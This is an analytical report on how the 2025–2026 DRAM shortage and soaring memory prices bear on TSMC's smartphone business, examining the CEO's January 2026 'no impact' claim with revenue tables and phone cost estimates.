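# TSMC, the memory shortage and its smartphone business: the January 2026 outlook

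## How TSMC earns its money and why memory ran short

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes the processors in Apple's iPhones and the AI chips that Nvidia sells to data centers, but not the memory chips that both products also need. Memory began to run short worldwide in late 2025, and within a year its price had risen about fivefold. TSMC nevertheless told analysts on 15 January 2026 that the shortage would not affect it. Whether that claim was reasonable depends on what TSMC sells and where the memory went.

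### Foundries, wafers and nodes

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD design processors but own no factories that could make them, so they pay TSMC to do it. TSMC has sold no chips under its own name since its founding in 1987, which assures customers that it will not compete with them. It made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. Its revenue that year was $122.4 billion, three quarters of it from companies headquartered in North America.

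Factories build chips on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a chip. A modern wafer measures 12 inches across and holds several hundred phone processors, or a few dozen of the largest AI chips. Foundries count their capacity in wafers. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million the year before, and for 2026 it planned to ship 16 to 17 million out of a capacity of 17 to 18 million. These totals don't show whether the newest production lines have spare capacity, because a line for old car chips cannot make the latest phone processor.

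Those lines differ by node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as 7-nanometer (N7) and 3-nanometer (N3). A smaller number means a newer node, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work, though the numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. The 3-nanometer node brought in 24% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, and all nodes of 7 nanometers and smaller together brought in 74%. TSMC began volume production on its first 2-nanometer node at the end of that year.

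TSMC also breaks down its revenue by platform, meaning the market where the chip is used. High-performance computing (HPC) accounted for 58% in 2025 and smartphones for 29%. The Internet of Things (connected devices such as smartwatches) and cars accounted for 5% each, and consumer electronics such as television sets for 1%; the rest fell outside these five platforms. HPC covers more than AI, since it also includes processors for PCs, tablets and game consoles. TSMC expected PC shipments to fall in 2026 and server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage, so its largest platform included both customers whose demand contributed to the memory shortage and customers hurt by it.

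TSMC's platforms overlap in the nodes they use. TSMC offers its newest nodes for premium phones and mostly older ones for mainstream phones, so the node is a rough guide to a phone's price. But AI chips also use advanced nodes, so 3-nanometer revenue may come from phones or AI chips.

Nearly everything TSMC makes is logic, the kind of chip that computes. Memory is a separate industry with its own factories. DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on at the moment, and NAND flash stores data when the power is off. Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, took about 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by the figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A phone maker buys its DRAM from one of them, gets its processor from a chip designer or designs its own, and puts the two together. TSMC is no party to the memory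 purchase, and when DRAM doubles in price, the cost of making a phone processor stays where it was. The shortage can reach TSMC only through its customers' orders. (AI chips bring memory closer to home, since TSMC's packaging method CoWoS joins the two, but there too the memory comes from the memory makers.)

### How AI data centers took the memory

An AI data center needs several kinds of DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips, sits beside each AI accelerator, the processor that does the heavy computing. The general-purpose processors use DRAM on plug-in modules. Some AI servers also use LPDDR5X, a low-power type found in phones, so phone and server makers compete for factory space and, in part, for the same product.

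Memory makers responded to this demand by moving production to their most profitable products. The market research firm IDC (2025) explained in December 2025 that they had shifted output to HBM and high-capacity server memory instead of expanding production of the types used in phones and PCs. Ordinary server memory seems to have contributed to the resulting shortage at least as much as HBM, which usually gets the blame. In October 2025, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), from TrendForce, a research firm whose memory price surveys the industry follows closely, forecast that standard DDR5 memory would be more profitable in 2026 than the HBM3e then in use. By then, cloud companies were also buying memory for general-purpose servers. One reason became clearer during 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rely heavily on general-purpose processors and the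 memory modules attached to them, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

That left less for other buyers. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), citing TrendForce's data, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 memory makers gave most of their additional capacity to servers, total shipments grew only modestly, and the makers' own inventories were at historic lows. The shortage also affected flash storage, because some manufacturers converted flash lines to the more profitable DRAM.

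Memory prices rose because buyers bid against each other for scarce supply, and some could afford to pay more than others. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported in November 2025 that cloud companies could tolerate higher memory costs, which forced other buyers to raise their own offers to secure any supply. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would absorb 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Since TrendForce also expected that spending to grow by half in 2027, their memory bill would more than double in a year, and makers of cheap phones cannot keep up with such bidders for long.

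Weak phone sales have so far freed little memory for the buyers who still want it. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported from TrendForce's October survey that phone production kept shrinking through the autumn of 2026, yet memory makers went on moving capacity to servers and phone makers' allocations stayed tight.

### Prices from late 2025 to the end of 2026

Large buyers purchase DRAM at contract prices, which they usually negotiate with memory makers each quarter. TrendForce forecasts these prices, and it repeatedly raised its forecasts in the first months of the shortage. It first expected prices of "conventional" DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and in October it raised that forecast to 18–23%. Prices actually rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

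On 5 January 2026, Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter. TSMC spoke to analysts on 15 January. On 2 February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90–95%, with phone memory at around 90% and PC memory at more than 100%. TSMC's management therefore gave its view when a severe shortage was already publicly known, but before outsiders had grasped how severe it was.

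Memory prices rose steeply again in the second quarter. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* gave TrendForce's forecast for that quarter. The increases then slowed, as Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported in October.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM contract price, change on previous quarter | DRAM industry revenue | Source |
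|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | $41.4 billion | TrendForce |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% (result) | $53.6 billion | Evertiq |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% (forecast) | about $97 billion (worked back from Q2 growth) | TrendForce, Evertiq |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion | EMSNow, Evertiq |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (estimate) | $192.6 billion | Evertiq, Evertiq |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | – | Evertiq |

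The increases up to the third quarter of 2026 compound to a contract price roughly five times that of a year earlier. This figure is approximate because several of the entries are forecasts, but the revenue column supports it. DRAM revenue grew 4.7-fold over the same four quarters, and higher volumes can explain only a small part of that. IDC analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, estimating that DRAM and flash costs rose by over 300% in a year, or more than fourfold.

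Memory prices have risen more slowly since the summer, but they are still rising. In December, TrendForce attributed the slowdown to long-term agreements, which now set price ceilings for nearly half of the volume customers buy, and to phone and PC makers nearing the most they can pay. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported the firm's forecast for 2027, in which increases taper from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in the last two and prices do not fall in any quarter.

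Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders also now take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity, according to IDC findings reported by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. This is a different half from TrendForce's, because a price ceiling protects the customer who has one, whereas committed capacity is unavailable to anyone else at any price. IDC expects new factories to serve AI and servers first, with relief only in the second half of 2028. Ten months earlier, in February, IDC's forecasters Popal and Jeronimo (2026) thought prices would stabilize by mid-2027. Samsung also warned in August that the shortage could last until 2028, as Amir (2026) reported in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*. Samsung profits from high prices and from customers who fear higher ones, but independent forecasters have moved to much the same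 date.

### Dearer memory and missing memory

A memory shortage can reduce a logic chipmaker's orders in two ways. The more familiar is through price. A phone maker that pays more for DRAM can accept a lower profit, fit less memory, or charge more for the phone. If it charges more, it sells fewer phones and orders fewer processors, and the foundry eventually gets fewer wafer orders. In July 2026, TrendForce forecast that phone brands would raise retail prices, lose sales and plan production more cautiously. By November the effect had reached the companies that design phone processors, whose shipments were heading for a fall of nearly 20% in 2026, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026).

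Higher memory prices hurt a phone's sales more when memory makes up more of its cost and when its buyers are more sensitive to price. If the memory in a phone used to cost $20 and now costs $80, passing on the extra $60 adds 6% to the price of a $1,000 phone and 40% to the price of a $150 phone. In practice, expensive phones contain more memory than cheap ones, so the difference is smaller than this, but cheap phones still have the larger percentage increase.

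A shortage can also mean that the memory does not arrive. A phone needs all of its parts, so a factory with ten million processors and eight million sets of DRAM can finish only eight million phones, even if buyers are waiting for ten million. PC makers came close to this position early in 2026. TrendForce reported in February that even the largest of them, which had already secured supply allocations, were running down their stocks. In the second quarter suppliers cut deliveries, and PC makers that received too little of what they had ordered had to buy elsewhere at higher prices. But memory makers allot much of their output months in advance, so a buyer willing to pay more may still not get chips in time for a product launch.

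The two effects also reach a foundry at different times. A phone maker that expects weaker sales orders fewer processors right away. When memory fails to arrive, the foundry may have already made and sold the processors. Its revenue can then look healthy until the customer notices its unused stock and cuts its next order.

TSMC was confident in January because most of its phone customers sell high-end models. Higher memory prices are less of a threat to these customers, because buyers of expensive phones can bear more of the cost. But a shortage could still hurt them unless they have also secured their supply. There was some evidence that they had, although PC makers had allocations as well. According to TrendForce, American phone brands began settling most of their first-quarter contracts in late 2025, while Chinese brands were still negotiating in February.

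Phone shipment figures cannot separate the effect of the memory shortage from that of higher prices, since both lower shipments, and forecasters tend to cite them together. ICTbusiness' *Smartphone Market Forecast to Decline 13 Percent in 2026* quoted IDC's Nabila Popal on "supply constraints and lower demand at higher price points". In its annual report, TSMC expected the phone market to decline in 2026 for both reasons. Inventories are more informative, because a phone maker with plenty of DRAM in stock is not waiting for DRAM. In the first half of 2026, phone brands accepted almost any price that memory makers quoted. By the third quarter they were bargaining hard, and TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* cited weak demand and elevated inventories in its outlook for the fourth. This suggests that by then high prices were limiting phone sales across the industry more than memory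 supply was, though industry-wide stocks don't help a company that lacks a specific chip.

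## What TSMC said about memory in January 2026

TSMC's executives mentioned the memory shortage three times during their call with analysts on 15 January 2026, in about 200 words altogether. Most of the call was about AI demand and the factories that would serve it. The wording here comes from TSMC's official transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). After the call, the company corrected several other statements and marked each correction, but it did not change either answer on memory, both given by C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive.

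### The prepared remarks

Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, reported that revenue from smartphone chips grew 11% in 2025 and made up 29% of total revenue. Wei then named two sources of "uncertainties and risk" for 2026, tariffs and rising component prices, and expected them to matter "especially in consumer related and price sensitive end market segments". He said TSMC would therefore be "prudent in our business planning".

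Wei did not use the word memory here, but it was the obvious component to have in mind, since DRAM contract prices had risen by nearly half in the previous quarter. He also did not estimate the size of the risk. He still expected the foundry industry, broadly defined to include packaging and testing, to grow 14% in 2026, and TSMC's own revenue to grow by close to 30% in US dollars. Despite its caution, TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on factories and equipment that year, up from $40.9 billion in 2025.

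### Two questions from analysts

Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley was the first to mention memory. He asked what TSMC assumed about PC and smartphone shipments, given the cost of memory, and how fast its sales of chips for networks and general servers could grow. Wei said, without giving a figure, that TSMC expected higher memory prices and therefore "very minimal" growth in the number of PCs and phones. But as far as TSMC could tell, its own customers had not changed their behavior. Wei said that TSMC supplies most high-end smartphones, which are less sensitive to memory prices. He said demand was still strong and TSMC was struggling to make enough wafers for these customers too.

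Even very minimal growth was an optimistic assumption. TrendForce's *Price Hikes on New Models Weigh on Sales* (2026), published on the day of the call, lowered the firm's forecast for 2026 phone production from a 2% fall to a 7% fall. TrendForce had expected a decline since November, and TSMC later adopted that view in its annual report. The difference matters less if the lost production is of cheap phones, which was Wei's point.

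Arthur Lai of Macquarie returned to the subject later in the call. He said investors were worried that expensive memory would weaken demand for consumer electronics in 2026 and particularly in 2027, and asked how TSMC's customers, and the companies that buy from them, would resolve the shortage. Jeff Su, the director of investor relations, who restates each question before an executive answers it, said that Wei had already covered 2026, so Lai wanted to know about the impact in 2027.

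Wei replied, "For TSMC, no impact." He said most of TSMC's customers now focused on high-end smartphones or PCs, where demand is less sensitive to component prices. He added that they continued to give TSMC "a very healthy forecast, this year and next year".

Lai had asked how customers would cope with the memory shortage and how memory prices would affect demand. Su narrowed the question to 2027 and dropped the first part, and Wei answered only about demand. Nobody on the call explained whether phone makers had secured enough DRAM to build the phones they were forecasting. Wei's point about price sensitivity does not cover the risk that they can't get enough memory.

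TSMC did not name Apple in either answer. Only Chan named it on the call, in a question about competition from Intel. Wei spoke of high-end smartphones and "my customers", and listeners could easily guess that he meant Apple among others, but he made no claim about Apple's orders, memory contracts or iPhone plans.

### The argument

Wei's two answers together make a short argument:

1. Demand for high-end phones and PCs is less sensitive to the price of memory than demand for cheaper ones.
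2. Most of TSMC's phone and PC customers focus on high-end devices.
3. These customers have given TSMC healthy forecasts for 2026 and 2027.
4. Therefore the memory shortage will have no impact on TSMC.

The premises are plausible, but they support a small impact rather than none. Demand less sensitive to price can still fall somewhat, and "most" leaves out the customers who sell cheaper devices.

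Wei also stated the premise about customers in two ways. He told Chan that TSMC supplies most high-end phones, and he told Lai that most of TSMC's customers focus on high-end phones or PCs. These are separate claims. If TSMC made the processors for all 300 million expensive phones sold in a year, and for 600 million cheap ones as well, it would supply every high-end phone, yet two thirds of its phone processors would go into cheap phones. The argument depends on the second claim, measured by revenue, because one large customer that sells cheap phones may buy more than several small ones that sell expensive phones. Wei did not break down TSMC's phone revenue by phone price.

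Wei could have made a stronger defense, at least of TSMC's total revenue, by pointing out that TSMC couldn't make all the chips its customers wanted. If a phone maker cut its order, TSMC would lose no revenue as long as another customer was waiting for the same production line. Wei told other analysts on the call that capacity was "very tight", and that the year's spending on new factories would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He came close to this argument when he told Chan that TSMC was still trying to narrow the gap between demand and supply, but he didn't connect it to memory.

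### Three meanings of "no impact"

Taken narrowly, "no impact" means that customers had not cut the forecasts they give TSMC. Outsiders do not see those forecasts, and Wei gave no numbers, but there is little reason to doubt him. Apple's outlook two weeks later was consistent with what he said. TrendForce's *Apple May Prioritize High-End iPhones in 2H26 as Memory Costs Rise* (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said on 29 January that memory costs had so far had only a limited effect on gross margin, and warned of a larger one in the following quarter. Apple still expected its revenue to grow 13–16% in that quarter. A company growing at that rate has little reason to order fewer processors, although Apple's forecast covered three months and Wei's answer covered two years.

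Wei gave neither a forecast of TSMC's phone revenue for 2026 and 2027 nor an estimate of what it would have been at normal memory prices. He would have needed both to show that phone revenue will not suffer, because it can grow and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. In the prepared remarks, he said that smartphones would contribute to TSMC's growth over the next several years, but he gave no rate. Bajarin (2026), in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, projected that TSMC's revenue from Apple would grow 20% in 2026 to about $27 billion. That would be consistent with phone revenue not suffering, but it is one analyst's model, and it includes the processors that Apple buys for Macs and iPads.

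Wei may also have meant that TSMC's total revenue would not suffer. TSMC forecast growth of close to 30% for 2026, and Wei's remarks on tight capacity partly support the idea that other orders would make up for lost phone orders. But TSMC could meet that forecast even if the memory shortage hurt its phone business. If phone revenue fell by a tenth, or about $3.5 billion, the rest of the business would have to grow by 46% for the total to rise 30%. If phone revenue stayed flat, the rest would have to grow by 42%. Both were possible, since HPC revenue had grown 48% in 2025.

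The narrow meaning is the safest one to attribute to Wei because the customers' forecasts were the only direct evidence he offered, though his words were much broader.

### Forecasts and sales

Customers tell TSMC how many chips they expect to need months before it is clear whether people will buy the phones.

Phone makers also had reasons besides expected demand to keep their plans high in January. TrendForce found that the big brands had not yet cut their first-quarter production much, although new models were selling worse than expected after price increases and some leading brands had unsold phones piling up. It expected the significant changes to production plans to come between the second and third quarters. A week after the call, TrendForce's *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that brands were holding off on reducing the memory volumes in their long-term agreements for 2026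 because they feared that suppliers would restrict their quotas later.

The same fear probably affects orders for processors. When TSMC cannot make enough for everyone, a customer that lowers its forecast may lose capacity to a competitor and not get it back. So the absence of forecast cuts by mid-January was only weak evidence about 2026, and even weaker evidence about 2027.

Wei had been much more suspicious of forecasts for AI chips. When an analyst raised the possibility of an AI bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous" about the demand, since a mistake would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them, asking what they used AI for, looking at evidence that it helped their business, and checking their finances. The equivalent for phones would be to ask retailers and network operators how many expensive models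 they were selling. TSMC may well have done this, since its planning system assesses demand from both the top down and the bottom up, but for phones Wei cited only what customers had told him.

### How the warning and the denial fit together

Wei warned about component prices in his prepared remarks and then denied, on the same call, that memory would affect TSMC. The two statements are compatible because he was warning about the consumer phone and PC markets, especially their price-sensitive buyers, and in his view TSMC sells mostly to the less price-sensitive part. He had made the same distinction to Chan, when he expected hardly any growth in devices but saw no change in his customers. KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reports that he kept to it later in the year, when he said that continuing increases in component prices could hurt the consumer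 electronics industry.

A company can also plan prudently for a loss that might happen even if it doesn't expect one. Wei's answer to Lai described what he expected.

Wei sounded more certain in his answer to Lai than in his prepared remarks. In the remarks he acknowledged that component prices were a risk of unknown size, but in the answer he expressed no doubt, even about 2027. Su had begun the call with the usual legal warning that actual results might differ materially from the executives' predictions, which formally covers this answer too. But Wei's evidence would have supported a more limited answer, that TSMC had seen no impact so far and expected none large enough to change its forecast.

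### How the press and analysts took it

Most of the immediate coverage was about AI. *TSMC plans record expenditure to meet AI demand* (Wang, 2026), a full account of the call in the *Taipei Times*, did not mention memory. *Why TSMC believes AI demand justifies record capex and long-term risk* (2026), in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, described the outlook as one of TSMC's most bullish in years.

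Investment analysts were just as impressed. According to KGI's broker note *Outstanding guidance* (2026), analysts had on average expected TSMC's first-quarter sales to stay flat or fall 3%, but TSMC forecast a 4% rise. In *Taiwan Semiconductor earnings*, Morningstar raised its estimate of what TSMC's shares were worth. Bajarin calculated that growth of close to 30% implied revenue of about $159 billion in 2026, $7 billion more than analysts had expected before the call. The open questions he listed afterwards were about packaging capacity and the new 2-nanometer node, not about memory. Because the forecast was so much better than expected, analysts had little reason to worry about the part that came from phones.

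In *TSMC's strong outlook fires up hopes of sustained AI boom*, Bloomberg's Wu and Savov (2026) reported Wei's answer about memory alongside a forecast from Macquarie, Lai's firm, that smartphone sales would fall 11.6% in 2026. They noted that TSMC still depended on iPhones and phones with Qualcomm's advanced processors for a substantial part of its business. They also wrote that Wei expected no impact because high-end phones were still selling well. This goes slightly further than Wei did, since he spoke of strong demand and healthy forecasts but gave no evidence about retail sales.

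In a separate DIGITIMES article, *TSMC sees memory price hikes unlikely to curb demand*, Han reported TSMC's view that component costs had a "limited impact". This is milder than what Wei told Lai and closer to what Wei's argument supports. The full headline added that Apple and Samsung were adapting to the higher prices, but TSMC had named neither company in its answers about memory.

Macquarie's forecast is consistent with Wei's answer, because a fall of 11.6% in the number of phones could be almost entirely in cheap models. It was more pessimistic than TrendForce's forecast of the same day, but other forecasters soon became similarly pessimistic. Later in January, TrendForce's *Smartphone Production May Drop Over 15%* set out a pessimistic case in which production would fall by roughly 15% or more, with cheap and mid-priced models under the greatest cost pressure. In late February, IDC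 (2026) forecast a 12.9% fall in shipments, and by August Popal and colleagues had raised that to 16.7%. Wei's assumption that the number of phones would still grow a little now looks badly wrong, and his claim about TSMC depends even more on which phones people stopped buying.

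## Smartphone chips in TSMC's 2025 revenue

TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose by roughly $4 billion in 2025, to about $36 billion, but their share of its total revenue fell from 35% to 29%. A loss of phone orders could therefore cost TSMC more money than before, but a smaller share of its revenue.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Revenue rose 31.6% in 2025, to 3,809 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$), or $122.4 billion. TSMC usually gives each platform's share as a whole percentage, but TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* list the amounts:

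| Platform | 2024, NT$ billion | 2025, NT$ billion | Growth | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 1,476.9 | 2,192.9 | 48% | 51.0% | 57.6% |
| Smartphone | 1,005.1 | 1,110.8 | 11% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| Internet of Things | 165.5 | 191.0 | 15% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Automotive | 139.3 | 186.7 | 34% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Consumer electronics | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Other | 59.5 | 79.6 | 34% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
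| Total | 2,894.3 | 3,809.1 | 32% | 100% | 100% |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 35% in 2024 to 29% in 2025 because smartphone revenue grew 10.5% while total revenue grew 31.6% (34.7% × 1.105 ÷ 1.316 ≈ 29.2%). The drop therefore doesn't show that phone customers were ordering less. To keep its 2024 share, smartphone revenue would have had to be another NT$212 billion (about $6.8 billion) higher.

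TSMC's revenue grew by NT$915 billion over the year. Phones contributed NT$106 billion of that, or 12%, and HPC contributed 78%.

### Two currencies and a rounding problem

TSMC's phone revenue grew 11% in NT dollars, but it grew faster in US dollars, which TSMC uses for nearly all its sales, according to its *2025Q3 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The US dollar fell from an average of NT$32.13 in 2024 to NT$31.11 in 2025, according to TSMC's quarterly management report, so each US dollar of sales converted into fewer NT dollars. As a result, total revenue grew 31.6% in NT dollars, compared with 35.9% in US dollars.

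Huang gave the platform growth rates on the January call without naming a currency, but the HPC figures show that he was using NT dollars. He reported 48% growth for HPC. In US dollars, HPC revenue rose from 51% of $90.1 billion to 58% of $122.4 billion, an increase of about 55%, or at least 52% allowing for rounding. The same calculation in NT dollars gives about 50%, with a possible range of 47–52%. The currency can't be determined from the phone figures alone because, after rounding, they fit 11% growth in either one.

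Converted to US dollars at average exchange rates, smartphone revenue rose 14%, from $31.3 billion to $35.7 billion. On this basis, smartphones accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue growth rather than 12%.

Rounded shares are accurate enough to estimate smartphone revenue for a single year. For 2025, 29% of $122.4 billion is $35.5 billion, which is $0.2 billion too low. Rounded shares are much less reliable for the change between two years, because each may be off by up to half a percentage point. Based on the rounded shares alone, smartphone revenue could have grown by anywhere from $2.9 billion to $5.0 billion in 2025. It actually grew by $4.4 billion.

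Rounding is a bigger problem for a single quarter. One percentage point of TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about $340 million, or 3% of that quarter's phone revenue. A one-point change in the smartphone share may therefore be mostly rounding.

### How phones lost their lead

HPC had already overtaken smartphones by 2022. The shares for 2022 and 2023 can be worked back from later growth rates. TSMC (2024) reported that smartphone revenue fell 8% in 2023 while HPC revenue was flat, and DIGITIMES reported growth of 23% and 58% respectively in 2024. Dividing the resulting amounts by the yearly totals in TSMC's 2023 annual report gives the first two rows:

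| Year | Smartphone revenue, NT$ billion | Smartphone share | HPC share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 890 | about 39% | about 41% |
| 2023 | about 820 | about 38% | about 43% |
| 2024 | 1,005 | 35% | 51% |
| 2025 | 1,111 | 29% | 58% |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell most in the years when phone revenue grew. It fell by only about one percentage point in 2023, when phone revenue declined, because total revenue declined too. Over the three years to 2025, phone revenue grew by about 25% while HPC revenue more than doubled.

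In the fourth quarter of 2023, the seasonal peak for phones, smartphone chips still matched high-performance computing (HPC) chips at 43% of TSMC's revenue each, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Posts Q4'23 Earnings*. By the fourth quarter of 2025, HPC's share had risen to 55% and smartphones' had fallen to 32%.

This decline made TSMC less vulnerable to a weak phone market. A 10% fall in smartphone revenue would have reduced total revenue by about 4% in 2022 and about 3% in 2025. But TSMC's smartphone revenue did fall in 2023, when its customers were working through excess stocks. That correction was over when phone shipments recovered, according to TSMC's 2024 annual report. A similar correction could follow if processors go unused for lack of memory.

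### The autumn peak

Apple and other phone makers launch important models in the autumn, so TSMC ships processors for them in the months before and during the launch. Its smartphone revenue therefore rises in the third quarter and peaks in the fourth. The quarterly amounts below are the differences between successive cumulative totals in TSMC's *2025Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* and later accounts.

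| Quarter | 2024, NT$ billion | 2025, NT$ billion | Change on the year | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 225.0 | 233.6 | 4% | 28% |
| Second | 222.5 | 250.0 | 12% | 27% |
| Third | 257.5 | 296.7 | 15% | 30% |
| Fourth | 300.1 | 330.5 | 10% | 32% |

The newest node usually follows the same pattern. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the 3-nanometer share of wafer revenue rose from 23% to 28%. Culpium's *TSMC Earnings Show AI Is Lifting All Boats* described a similar jump a year earlier as normal for iPhone season. However, the fourth-quarter rise in smartphone revenue has shrunk from 27% in 2023, according to AllMind AI's *TSM Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, to 17% in 2024 and 11% in 2025.

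Part of the 11% rise in phone revenue came from the exchange rate. The NT dollar weakened between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, though it strengthened over the full year. In US dollars, phone revenue rose only about 7%, and HPC revenue, up 4% in NT dollars, was flat. TSMC's total revenue grew by $0.6 billion that quarter and its phone revenue by $0.7 billion, so phones accounted for all of the growth. These were the last results before Wei's answer on memory, which came just after the seasonal high in phone revenue.

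Smartphone revenue normally drops sharply after the fourth quarter. It fell 22% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, long before memory ran short. Huang warned of this "smartphone seasonality" in TSMC's January 2025 earnings release, as he had a year earlier. In the January 2026 release, TSMC (2026) left the warning out and forecast higher total revenue for the first quarter. Stronger demand for other chips could explain that forecast even if phone revenue dropped as usual. Because of the seasonal drop, the fairest way to look for an effect of the memory shortage is to compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

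### More phones or more revenue per phone

Most of the growth in TSMC's smartphone revenue in 2025 came from higher revenue per phone. In its annual report, TSMC estimated that worldwide phone shipments rose about 3%, helped by a subsidy program in China. Its smartphone revenue rose 14% in US dollars, so its revenue per phone shipped worldwide, including phones that contain none of its chips, rose about 11%. In 2024, shipments rose 4% and TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 23% in NT dollars.

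Newer nodes are one likely reason. When a customer moves a processor from the 5-nanometer to the 3-nanometer node, TSMC can charge more for the wafer, which also costs more to make. Huang said in January that equipment for 2-nanometer capacity is substantially more expensive than equipment for the same amount of 3-nanometer capacity. TSMC can also raise prices on an existing node.

Phones may also contain more silicon made by TSMC. The smartphone platform includes the main processor and companion chips for radio, power management, sensors and displays. A phone maker can add more companion chips or ask for a larger processor, for example to run AI features on the phone. TSMC's revenue per phone would also rise if its customers won sales from companies that use another foundry, or if buyers chose more expensive models. TSMC does not report any of these effects separately.

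TSMC shipped 16% more wafers in 2025, and its average revenue per 12-inch equivalent wafer also rose by about 16%, from roughly $6,100 to $7,000. Higher volume and more valuable wafers therefore both seem to have contributed to company-wide growth. But HPC dominated that growth, so the balance between the two may have been quite different for phones.

Revenue by node does not settle the matter either. Revenue from the 3-nanometer node rose 73%, and TSMC had attributed demand for it in 2024 to both smartphones and HPC. Phone customers may have moved a lot of work to that node from the 5-nanometer one, which would raise 3-nanometer revenue much more than total phone revenue.

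Laura Chen of Citigroup asked in October 2025 whether growth in 2026 would come from newer nodes, higher prices or more wafers. Wei answered "all the above", according to Refinitiv's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). He was talking about the whole company, and he did not say how much each would contribute.

Higher revenue per phone gives TSMC some protection when people buy fewer phones. If revenue per phone rose another 11% in 2026, shipments could fall by almost 10% before smartphone revenue declined. With the same 11% rise, the 16.7% fall in shipments that IDC forecast in August 2026 would reduce smartphone revenue by about 8% if it affected all kinds of phones equally. The loss would be smaller if the fall were mainly in cheap phones.

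### What the 29% cannot show

TSMC does not break down its smartphone revenue by customer, phone price or node. The 29% figure therefore cannot confirm Wei's premise about expensive models, because it does not separate premium iPhone processors from those for cheap Android phones.

TSMC's smartphone revenue doesn't measure its dependence on Apple, because that figure includes other customers' phone chips and excludes Apple's Mac and iPad processors.

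TSMC's breakdown of revenue by country doesn't show how much depends on Chinese phone brands, because it assigns revenue mainly to the country where the customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese phone brand buys a processor from Qualcomm, TSMC counts the revenue as American. Revenue from customers based in China fell 1% in 2025, but Chinese brands could still have sold more phones containing TSMC's chips.

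## Expensive and cheap phones under rising memory prices

Sales of expensive phones held up much better than sales of cheap ones in 2026, as Wei had expected. But the prices of expensive phones also rose considerably, and Qualcomm, a TSMC customer that is strongest in premium phones, still lost a large part of its phone revenue. Outsiders can only estimate how much that loss affected TSMC.

### What memory adds to the price of a phone

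The market research firm Counterpoint Research takes phones apart and estimates what their components cost. In July, its *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimated that the parts of a low-end phone cost 70% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, almost entirely because of memory. Parts cost 52% more for mid-priced phones and nearly 50% more for premium phones. In premium phones, DRAM had overtaken the main processor as the most expensive component.

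These are percentages of the parts cost, but buyers care about the price of the phone. Counterpoint Research's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* (2026) estimated in March that parts for a premium phone would cost over $150 more by the end of June than in early 2025. Its example was a phone with a wholesale price of about $800. Counterpoint gave only the percentage for cheap phones, so the example below assumes that a $150 phone contained $70–90 of parts in 2025.

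| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Price in 2025 | $150 | $800 |
| Parts cost in 2025 | $70–90 (assumed) | about $300 (implied) |
| Increase in parts cost | 70%, or $49–63 | nearly 50%, or over $150 |
| Increase as a share of the price | 33–42% | 19% or slightly more |

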